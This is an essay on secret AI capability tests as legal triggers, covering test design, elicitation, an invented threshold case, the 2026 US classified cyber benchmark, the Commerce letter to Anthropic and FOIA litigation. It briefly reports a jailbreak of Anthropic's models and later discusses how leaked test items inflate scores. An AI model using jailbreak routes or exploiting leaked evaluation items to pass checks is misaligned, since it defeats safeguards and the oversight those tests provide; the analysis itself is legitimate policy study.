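# Secret AI capability tests and the legal right to know the standard

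## Capability tests, legal triggers and the right to know the rule

In AI governance, a capability test is a set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that measures whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as giving expert help with work on pathogens or breaking into computer systems. AI companies and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run these tests on new models and keep many of the questions secret. When a score only informs a company's own decisions, the secrecy mostly concerns the company and its critics. But once a law attaches duties to the score, the secrecy conflicts with an old legal principle that people bound by a rule must be able to find out what it requires and to dispute how officials apply it to them.

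### The parts of a test

Designers begin with the capability they want to measure, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls the "measurement construct" in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define the construct precisely in advance and to acknowledge what it leaves out. Evaluators can hardly let a model attempt the dangerous act itself, so they use "proxy tasks". In the usual procedure, as Barnett and Thiergart describe it in *Declare and Justify* (2024), evaluators work out how a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks related to those routes to harm, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, they take some action, such as holding back release.

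A failed test is reassuring only if the proxy is something a model must master before it can do the dangerous thing. Barnett and Thiergart point out that an unforeseen route to the same harm would invalidate the inference from a failed test to safety. A developer whose model scores high will object that the score doesn't prove the model is dangerous, because a skill can be necessary for causing harm without being nearly sufficient.

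A test's individual questions or tasks are its items, and the full set is its item bank. Two testers can use the same named test but different items. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, has 279 questions, but 172 need images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only the other 107 and warns against treating them as performance on the complete test.

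A harmless task from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) shows how the remaining parts fit together. Models are asked to write a script that makes a laboratory robot carry out a routine procedure for joining pieces of DNA. The model gets written instructions, a command line, a Python environment, biology software, web search and a simulator of the robot. A program then checks whether the script runs and whether the volumes, reagents and incubation are right, using criteria the designers fixed beforehand. Nine human experts, with up to five hours each, averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had perfect scores in all ten runs. Without the human average, readers would have little idea whether a score was high.

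A model's test score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show what it can do through prompting and supporting software. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain kind of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Any threshold between 5% and 71% would have placed the model below it in the first test and above it in the second. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a score is a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score is weak evidence that it can do no more.

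The scoring rule, which turns graded answers into a number, can also affect whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each item on any one attempt, and attempts are independent. With one attempt per item, the expected score is 10%. If the tester allows three attempts and counts an item as solved when any of them succeeds, it rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Both are legitimate measurements of different things. The International Network therefore tells evaluators to document the aggregation method along with the metric.

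The last two elements are the result and the threshold, which is the score or level of capability at which some consequence follows. A threshold may support a firm conclusion only for scores on one side of it. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), calls for developers to state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those ranges before running the test. In its example, a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, but a score of 60% or above is only a reason to test further.

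### From a company's decision to a legal trigger

Companies already act on the results of capability tests, and they have considerable freedom in how they do so. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a study of biological risk in language models, Anthropic applied a demanding tier of safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 after its own assessment, although the model stayed below the company's threshold for helping experts pursue novel biological weapons. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for weapons of mass destruction but took precautions with both anyway. A company can act before a model reaches the threshold because it sets the threshold itself, and it can also rerun the test or revise the threshold later.

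A voluntary policy can also leave the standard vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to make "a compelling case" that it has mapped the important threats. The reviewers scored the method at 25% for precision, partly because the developer did not explain how it would make that case. Such vagueness is a weakness in a voluntary policy, but in a statute that binds other people it would be grounds for a legal challenge.

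A legal trigger is a condition that, once met, places a legal duty or restriction on a developer. The best-known one in AI law uses the amount of computation in training rather than a capability test. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computational operations, and the developer must then assess and mitigate risks and report serious incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but it is measurable. A developer can estimate it before training starts and tell whether the rule applies without asking anyone.

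A capability test is attractive because it sits nearer the other end. But a developer can no longer calculate its own legal position, and if the test items are secret, it cannot run the official test itself either. Public bodies have so far mostly avoided this problem by keeping their tests voluntary. The UK institute tests models by agreement with developers, and Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), pairs a classified US benchmark with a voluntary framework.

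Once the trigger is mandatory, the developer can no longer treat the score as one consideration among several. The California report observes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds are discrete, so two almost identical models can have quite different obligations. Errors in the test also become errors in applying the law. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that if flawed or compromised benchmarks are pervasive, rules that depend on benchmark scores have an unreliable basis. The paper mainly discusses dangerous models that pass, but a flawed test can also fail a harmless model, and that is the error developers take to court.

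### Reasons for secrecy, and what due process asks

Some test items are information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Publishing test items can also expose a model or its makers to them. This contamination means the score no longer measures the capability.

These considerations conflict with due process, the legal guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away a protected interest. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies the American version to a scheme in which developers would need government approval to release a model. Courts look for notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. They weigh the private interest at stake (here, mostly the commercial value of the model), the risk of a mistaken decision, the value of further safeguards in reducing that risk, and the state's own interest, including the burden of those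 safeguards.

The two demands that matter most for a secret test are notice of the rule and a fair chance to contest its application. "Notice" has two senses that are easily confused. A letter telling a developer that proceedings have begun is notice of a case. Fair notice is the part of due process that requires a rule to be clear and available enough to follow. A regulator could send the letter promptly without having given anyone the means to comply beforehand.

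Mark and Scher rate the due process concerns about approval schemes as negligible, although they want regulators to act on "clear and identifiable standards". That assessment seems right for the schemes they have in mind, which resemble the licensing of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. It less clearly applies to a secret test. Secrecy increases the risk of a mistaken decision, because the party with the strongest motive to find an error cannot look for one.

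### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. A statute places duties on the developer of any model that succeeds on at least 20% of a defined class of biology tasks. The regulator draws 200 items at random from a secret bank of 1,000 and tests a model on them. The model succeeds on 46, or 23%. The regulator tells the developer the score and declares that the statute covers the model. The developer disputes the result.

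The 23% result can be disputed even if every answer was graded correctly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. The 23% describes only 200 items, while the statute refers to a class of tasks. To apply the result to that class, the regulator must generalise from the 200 items to the question bank, and then assume that the bank fairly represents the class.

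If that assumption holds, the usual 95% interval for the model's success rate across the class is roughly 17% to 29%, which includes the statutory threshold of 20%. A model with a true rate just under 20%, which the statute would not cover, would still get 46 or more items right about one time in six. This does not show that the regulator is wrong, since the best single estimate is still 23% and the true rate could as easily be above that as below it. But somebody has to decide whether a best estimate is enough to impose a duty, and the statute as described does not specify this.

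A few grading errors could change whether the statute covers the model. If seven of the 46 successes turned out to be failures, the score would drop to 39 out of 200, or 19.5%, and the model would fall outside the statute. If the regulator instead had to discard faulty items, losing eight that the model had passed would have the same effect, since 38 out of 192 is just under 20%.

### Hiding the items, the threshold or the reasons

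In the invented case, a regulator might hide three separate things about the test, and hiding each one would deprive the developer of something different.

If the test items are secret but the statute defines the class well and the regulator publishes its protocol and scoring rule, the developer has notice, because it can write similar tasks, test its model before release and form a fair idea of where it stands. It cannot check the 46 answers. NIST (2026) has a working example of this arrangement in its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which runs models on hidden data and publishes the task, the metric, the scores and the measures of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary and carries no legal duty, so the programme has not faced a challenge from an unwilling developer, but it does show that a tester can hide the data and still publish the standard. Even the items can be partly visible.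 McCaslin and colleagues accept a sample question with the sensitive parts blacked out, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is.

Suppose that the regulator shows the developer everything except the 20% threshold. The developer could read all 200 items, agree with every grade and still not know whether 46 was too many. It also couldn't have planned to stay below the threshold. Neither of the usual reasons for secrecy obviously justifies withholding the threshold, since nobody learns any biology from the figure "20%" and a model gains no skill by training on it. A regulator might have another reason, for instance that developers who know the number will engineer a score just below it. That may be a good argument in some cases, but the regulator would have to defend it separately.

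Knowing the rule is different from knowing the reasons for a decision. If the statute and the threshold are public but the regulator's letter contains only the word "covered", the developer knows the rule but not the score, the number of items, how the testers prompted the model or what tools they supplied. It therefore cannot tell whether to dispute the grading, the sampling, the elicitation or the reading of the statute. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020), which concerns automated decisions about individuals, argues that people need a good explanation of how a decision was made before they can judge whether to contest it. A company with its own laboratory is better placed than most individuals to contest a decision, but it still can't rebut a finding it has not seen.

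Public criticism tends to target all of this secrecy at once. A Semafor commentary on the US government's plans for assessing frontier models objected to keeping the whole process secret, remarking that there are no "secret tests for car safety". The comparison is fair against a regime that hides everything, but it has less force against the regulator in the invented case, who has hidden only the test items. Even so, the developer's lawyers will ask to see those items, because seven answers separate it from a different legal result.

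## The US classified benchmark of 2026

The largest scheme for sorting AI models by a secret test began on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It covers cyber capabilities, meaning a model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the order to an April announcement by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at this. Participation is officially voluntary, but ten days after the order the government used a different law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Officials have kept almost everything about the scheme from the public.

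### What the order classifies

Section 3 of the order gave a group of agencies 60 days, until August 1, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model should count as a "covered frontier model" (section 3(a), as printed in the Federal Register). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read strictly, that phrase refers to choosing the threshold. The order doesn't name anyone to apply the threshold to a particular model, although the NSA is the obvious candidate. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer isn't guaranteed to see the assessment of its own model.

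The word "classified" describes the benchmarking process. Section 3(a) does not expressly classify the threshold that this process produces. The *Complaint* (2026) from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for records of the scheme, treats both the process and the threshold as classified. If that reading is right, the government is withholding the threshold as well as the test items.

Section 3(b), which calls for the voluntary framework, does not contain the word "classified". The only confidentiality it mentions protects developers' models while the government has access to them. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. An earlier plan allowed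 90 days, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

The right to ask comes closest, of anything in the order, to fair notice. It resembles a private ruling from a tax authority, since the developer learns where one model stands before release without learning the rule. But the developer would be unable to check the answer or use it to predict the status of its next model.

Two further provisions limit the order's legal effect. Section 3(c) disclaims any authority to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, and section 5(c) states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. As written, the scheme therefore has a capability test and a threshold, but covered status puts no legal duty on a developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that if major developers decline to take part, the review will miss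 their models.

### The June 12 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, seven weeks before the benchmark was due, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

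The legal form was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS does not publish these letters. It has sent them fairly regularly to exporters of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, usually about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this use unprecedented.

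Protect Democracy alleges that Commerce gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, gives the time of receipt as 5:21 pm in Washington but does not mention a deadline. Either way, Anthropic had no time to contest the directive first. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

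Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, which let lawyers see which provisions Lutnick had cited. One covers exports for military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd, because the restriction applied to foreign nationals from every country and Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use. The rule on foreign nationals inside the United States requires that a model's technology be "released". The essay also doubts that sending a prompt and getting a reply does this, since the user never sees the weights or the code. Commerce could answer that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its replies. The essay considers that answer weak, because the same rule exempts compiled software even though someone could, with enough work, reconstruct the source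 code from it.

Members of Congress knew little more. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), released by Rep. Liccardo's office, pieced together the form of the action from public accounts and conversations with experts.

Anthropic had to infer the government's reasons. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and it said the government had given it only verbal evidence. After reviewing a report that it believed had prompted the letter, Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, and outsiders could not compare its account with the government's because the government had not published one. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* later attributed the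 controls to warnings about jailbreaks from Amazon and other companies.

The decision was not based on a benchmark. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "entirely arbitrary" and said it did not rest on a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. At a House hearing in July, BIS undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

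The letter is therefore an example of secret reasons rather than a secret test. Anthropic knew exactly what it had to stop doing, but not which finding had prompted the order, what standard its models had failed to meet or what would satisfy Commerce. Even if the benchmark in section 3(a) had been ready and public, Anthropic might not have learned these things from it. The benchmark measures what a model can do, whereas Anthropic understood the dispute to be about whether a capable model's safeguards would hold.

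The restrictions ended almost as abruptly. On June 26 Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", citing significant progress in talks between the company and the government. The letter's term "Covered Models" seems to mean the models under the licence requirement, although it resembles the executive order's term. On June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic announced the change in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces. Protect Democracy's complaint states that the government has published neither the names of the trusted partners nor the criteria for choosing them.

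### Recourse under the export-control statute

A company that thinks a federal agency has acted unreasonably can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside arbitrary decisions. The act also sets procedures for rulemaking and formal hearings. Export controls are largely exempt, because section 4821(a) of title 50 (official text on govinfo) removes functions under the export-control statute from the act's sections on procedure and judicial review.

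The important exception to the exemption here is for civil penalties. Before Commerce imposes one, section 4819(c)(2) entitles the accused company to notice and a hearing on the record. To get that hearing, Anthropic would have had to disobey the letter, risking criminal charges as well, and wait for Commerce to seek a penalty. Otherwise it could apply for a licence or appeal within the department that had issued the order.

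Some claims probably survive the exemption. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court read a similar exclusion in the previous export statute as allowing constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded their statutory powers. The company Legion Legaltech made a claim of the second kind in a suit filed on June 23, arguing that model access is not an export. It also argued that the models' outputs are informational materials that the government may not control.

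The exemption does more to weaken Anthropic's main objection, that other public models can find the same flaws. This objection amounts to saying that Commerce treated like cases differently, which is a standard argument for calling a decision arbitrary. In most areas of regulation, a court would have to consider it. Under section 4821(a), Anthropic would have had to recast it as a constitutional claim, and courts rarely second-guess national security judgments on that basis. Anthropic negotiated instead and had its models back within three weeks. A company with less bargaining power might not have done as well.

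### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said it did so at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress quotes both statements and a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

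Nobody has reported a formal order in this case. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration, while the Center for American Progress infers that the company had taken note of what had just happened to Anthropic. That inference is plausible, since two weeks earlier the government had shown it could shut down a leading model within hours. But OpenAI may also have thought a staged release was sensible for a model with strong cyber capabilities, or that cooperating would earn it goodwill.

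OpenAI waited for an approval whose criteria nobody outside the talks has seen. The benchmark was not due until August, so if officials measured GPT-5.6 against a threshold, they did so before the order required them to have one.

### The framework of August 1

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework had met its deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official explained that things being "unclassified" did not mean that "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to an Axios report quoted in Protect Democracy's complaint.

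The next day White House staff went through the framework with invited technology companies. Most of what the public knows comes from people who heard about those meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. During the 30-day review, the models are kept in high-security environments with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions close to release.

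This definition does not match the one in the order. Section 3(a) bases its definition on measured cyber capability, which does not depend on whether a model's weights are open. If the reporting is accurate, two models with the same benchmark score could have different statuses. The exemption may have a practical reason, since a government cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, but that reason is unrelated to the test.

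A developer also cannot tell whether its model is "state-of-the-art" by testing that model alone, because the term is a comparison with other models, some of which may be unreleased. A model that was covered in August could fall behind by December even if no one changed it. A developer would learn more from a published score on a secret test than from this definition. The classified threshold may be more precise, but a company that cannot see it has only the three vague phrases to go on.

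Companies that the White House did not invite get even those only through the press. Sources told Axios that the framework would probably exclude many firms with less advanced systems.

### The suit for the text

Protect Democracy tried to get the document under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which allows anyone to request federal records. On August 7 it sent a request to the Commerce Department's BIS (Protect Democracy, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026) and parallel requests to the Treasury and two White House offices. It asked for fast handling, arguing that new models were going through the review every few weeks. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than the usual 20 days. On September 1, still without any records, Protect Democracy sued in federal court in Washington and asked for a preliminary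 injunction (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

The complaint seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for access to models. It expressly excludes classified information and does not request the benchmarks or thresholds. The suit therefore accepts the secrecy of section 3(a) for the sake of argument and challenges only the secrecy around section 3(b).

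In September the White House science office produced 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found nearly all of the substance redacted and could identify little beyond two officials who had joined the discussion. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records. On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement reached in September.

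Its letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld document and gives the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the entries, which total 60 pages.

| Withheld records | Date | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
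| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers national security secrets, and Exemption 3 covers material that another statute protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information. The government says it drew the lists of trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. Exemption 5 protects privileged communications inside the government, including legal advice and deliberation before a decision.

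Withholding the framework under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the White House's position in August. The exemption covers only properly classified records, and the official who spoke to reporters had treated the framework as unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the document may have been classified later, which the 2009 executive order on classification allows even after a FOIA request arrives, subject to extra approvals. Perhaps only some passages are classified, such as any that describe the benchmark. But FOIA would then require the government to release whatever it could reasonably separate, and according to the letter nothing can be separated, which would be unusual for a seven-page document about a voluntary programme.

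The other grounds for withholding the framework are also doubtful. The 2015 act mainly protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, but officials wrote this document. Exemption 5 fits drafts and advice better than a finished policy that agencies apply to outsiders. Courts often treat such a policy as "working law" that an agency must disclose. The case for withholding the trusted-partner lists looks stronger, because a company's customer list is ordinary confidential business information.

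By the government's own description in the index, officials were telling AI labs on June 25 which partners could have early access to "a covered model". That was five weeks before the date on the framework, and before the deadline for the threshold meant to decide which models are covered. Either officials had an earlier standard or they were using the label without one.

The draft executive order is the source cited for the scheme's legal authority, so the public still does not know what statute, if any, the government relies on. Bot Mutiny reported on November 6 that it had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

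### The argument over secrecy

The government has given only a brief public defence of its secrecy. In the October letter, it asserts that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", but it has not explained in public how releasing seven pages of procedure would cause such damage. The case for keeping the benchmark itself secret is easier to make, because a good cyber test may contain working attacks or unpatched flaws, and could also reveal what the NSA knows how to do. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the scheme's secrecy, accepts that the evaluations should not give away information useful for an attack.

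A different defence is that there may not be much to disclose yet. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) wrote in September that the covered-model benchmark appeared to have missed its August deadline, although the White House said the framework was finished on time. In July, the Congressional Research Service had noted that the order did not make clear who would do the technical work or with what resources. A seven-page document that leaves key terms undefined would be consistent with officials still improvising the scheme.

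If the standard is short, general and unfinished, the secrecy is less sinister than some critics suppose, but the problem of notice is worse, because officials can decide each case as it comes and a developer could not learn the rule even from a leaked copy. A short and general document should also be among the easiest to publish.

Secrecy in voluntary testing is not new either. NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service. Few people treated that as a rule-of-law problem, presumably because a poor result did not obviously threaten a product's release. After June 2026, developers had reason to think a poor result might threaten a release.

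Cato's objection is mainly about trust. An evaluation should let outsiders know whether a company's safety claims hold up, and a secret one cannot, regardless of whether the government approves or blocks the model. Cato wants targeted restrictions on dangerous details but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model, the meaning of "state of the art" or the evaluation criteria. This resembles the invented case, in which the regulator published the rule but kept the items secret.

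The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries more about favouritism. Its hypothetical examples are a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other, and a president who holds back one company's release to help a competitor. The centre concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It proposes letting the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Conner (2026), who wrote the centre's article, returned to the subject in October. *The Many Open Questions* lists matters that are still unsettled, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

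For smaller developers, the main complaint is exclusion. Protect Democracy argues on their behalf that new entrants depend on access to frontier systems, that competitors cannot tell what trusted partners know, and that independent open-source programmers seem to have no way of becoming partners. Many of these firms will never build a model near the threshold, and those that release open models are exempt in any case. They are disadvantaged because a rival may get weeks of early access to a powerful tool, with time to find and fix flaws in its own software, under criteria that they cannot read or try to meet.

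### Whether a voluntary scheme can violate due process

A due process claim against the classified benchmark as written would probably fail, however vague or secret the standard. On the face of the order, a developer can ignore the framework and release its model without breaking any law, so a company that accepts an invitation has not obviously lost any interest that due process protects. Section 5(c), which stops anyone from suing to enforce the order, is a lesser obstacle because an executive order cannot cancel constitutional rights.

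A developer would do better to argue that the scheme is not really voluntary. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The state maintained that distributors were free to ignore the advice, but the Court looked at how the system worked in practice and treated it as unlawful censorship. It also objected that publishers got no notice or hearing before the commission listed their books. The case concerned freedom of the press, so it does not transfer directly to model releases, but it shows that a court can examine whether a scheme described as voluntary is voluntary in practice.

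The evidence of coercion in 2026 is suggestive but incomplete. In *Bantam Books*, the same body made the threat and the request in the same notices. Here the threat went to Anthropic under the export-control statute, and the known request went to OpenAI, which agreed to it. A court would want evidence connecting the two, such as a warning from an official to OpenAI that refusal would bring a similar letter, but no such warning is public. The Mondaq briefing suggests that participation may become "de facto mandatory" because refusing could invite national security scrutiny and harm a company's reputation. Scrutiny by officials might help a coercion claim, but bad publicity alone would not, because the state would not have taken anything away.

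A developer that proved coercion might have a better argument than due process. Another Just Security essay argues that the order could not lawfully have imposed a permit system, because it invokes no statute that authorises one. The developer could therefore argue that the government had no power to compel it at all, and a court that agreed would not have to decide how much of the benchmark the developer was entitled to see.

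Would-be trusted partners have a harder case. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a person has a protected interest in a government benefit only if some rule creates a legitimate claim to it. An excluded company would need to point to criteria it had satisfied, which it can't do if the criteria are secret or officials simply choose whom they like.

Anthropic's position on June 12 was much stronger than any of these. It had a product on sale, and an order backed by penalties stopped it from selling that product to a large class of customers. Under due process, the government can sometimes act first in an emergency and hear the affected party afterwards, but the hearing must still be prompt and meaningful, which is difficult if the party hasn't been told the reasons. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, so no court had to decide the point in a case brought by Anthropic. Future developers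 would not have to prove that they had been coerced under Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act, because it would, according to Faegre Drinker, replace the voluntary scheme with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties.

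## Deciding what must stay secret, and from whom

The 2026 executive order classified an entire benchmarking process, so officials did not have to decide which parts of it were sensitive. A regulator whose test triggers legal duties will have to decide before long, because a developer's lawyers will ask for each part separately. Whether the regulator can justify withholding a part depends on whom it needs to keep that part secret from.

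If a test question could help someone make a weapon, the regulator must keep it from people who might do so. The developer isn't normally among them. Its vetted biosecurity staff could read the question without adding to the danger, and some may already know more than it contains. Secrecy also helps prevent contamination, which happens when companies gathering training data pick up test questions. A question about routine DNA assembly is useless to an attacker, but the regulator must still keep it from the developer above all, and from anyone who might post it online.

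Hazard secrecy and contamination secrecy also last for different lengths of time. A hazardous item has to stay secret for as long as its content is dangerous. Contamination can't change the score of a model that has already finished the test, so the regulator could show the developer a harmless item the next day, provided it never used that item on a later model.

### What an attacker could learn

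*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several ways in which true information can do harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or even the knowledge that something is possible, from which a capable person can work out the details. An attention hazard can arise from facts that are already public. An attacker has many options and doesn't know which are best, so pointing out a few potent ones saves a long search.

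A capability test can contain all three kinds of hazard. A cyber item may include a working attack (a data hazard), and a task may combine known laboratory techniques in a way nobody has published (an idea hazard). A thousand harmless questions about the same few viruses would show which viruses the government fears most (an attention hazard).

Bostrom also lists cases in which people generally accept that ignorance is useful, including national security, measuring the placebo effect, and setting mental challenges for study. Researchers withhold information from patients in a drug trial because it would spoil the measurement, not because they think the patients are dangerous. The same reasoning underlies contamination secrecy.

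Liu and colleagues withheld very little of ABC-Bench. They published the task descriptions, tools, scoring criteria and human scores, but left out the prompt for one of the three tasks, in which a model designs DNA fragments that would get past the checks synthesis companies run on orders. They cite attention hazard and add that the benchmark's tasks cover capabilities already in the public literature. The second point doesn't quite fit the omitted task, because they write elsewhere that no published protocol exists for it. Idea hazard seems the better reason. Readers lose little from the omission, since they still learn that human experts averaged 0.22 on the task and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 0.78.

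*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents refuse dangerous biology requests. The team published only two of its 107 tasks. In 46 of the tasks, the danger is concealed, for instance in an attached file describing a toxin. The other 61 are analyses adapted from published research. The team cites accepted biosecurity practice for restricting the full set, but that is a weak reason to withhold methods that are already published, unless collecting them in one place would draw dangerous attention to them. Contamination would be a better reason, since a developer with all 107 tasks could tune its filters to them.

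SecureBio, the research organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, reduces the hazard by excluding overtly hazardous material from the questions. The test still covers practical methods with dual-use potential, which could help both researchers and attackers. In a project note for a test of practical laboratory skills, apparently this one or a forerunner, the organisation said that the test would not be open access, but that SecureBio might publish part of it or grant conditional access.

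The remaining hazard in questions like these is debatable. In April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full test, which then had 322 questions, and beat every expert who had taken it. By November, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had reached 56.4% on the text-only questions of a revised version, where experts scored 21.1%. An attacker would probably learn more by asking such a model for help than by reading the questions, so contamination may now be the stronger reason to keep a test at this level secret.

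The hazard is more obvious with cyber tests. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* warns that detailed benchmarks could give attackers a roadmap for evaluating or improving their own systems. There is some evidence that public benchmarks are easy to beat. In Axios's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, from July 2026, the co-founder of Armadin, a security-testing company, said its agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise. It isn't clear from this whether the agents got better at hacking, which would be useful to attackers, or only at the benchmarks, which would be contamination or something close to it.

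### What a developer could learn

*CoEval* (2026) trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100% on them, ahead of GPT-4o mini, a far stronger model, at 84.5%. It lost that lead on 100 fresh questions testing the same capability, scoring 74% to GPT-4o mini's 81%.

*CleanScore* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which researchers trained four models from different families on the public wording of 100 items. Accuracy on the leaked wording rose 25 percentage points relative to control items that had not leaked. It also rose on paraphrases, so rewording a leaked item may not fully restore its value as a test question. In both studies, researchers deliberately trained models on the items. A question that appears once in a huge mass of web text would presumably have a weaker effect.

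Even so, a gain of 25 percentage points on a minority of items could change a legal result. In the invented case described earlier, a model with a true success rate of 18%, below the statutory threshold of 20%, would pass 36 of the 200 items on average. Suppose 40 of the 200 items had leaked, and the model's chance of passing each of them rose by 25 points. The model would then be expected to pass ten more items, or 46 in total, the same score that led the regulator to declare the model covered.

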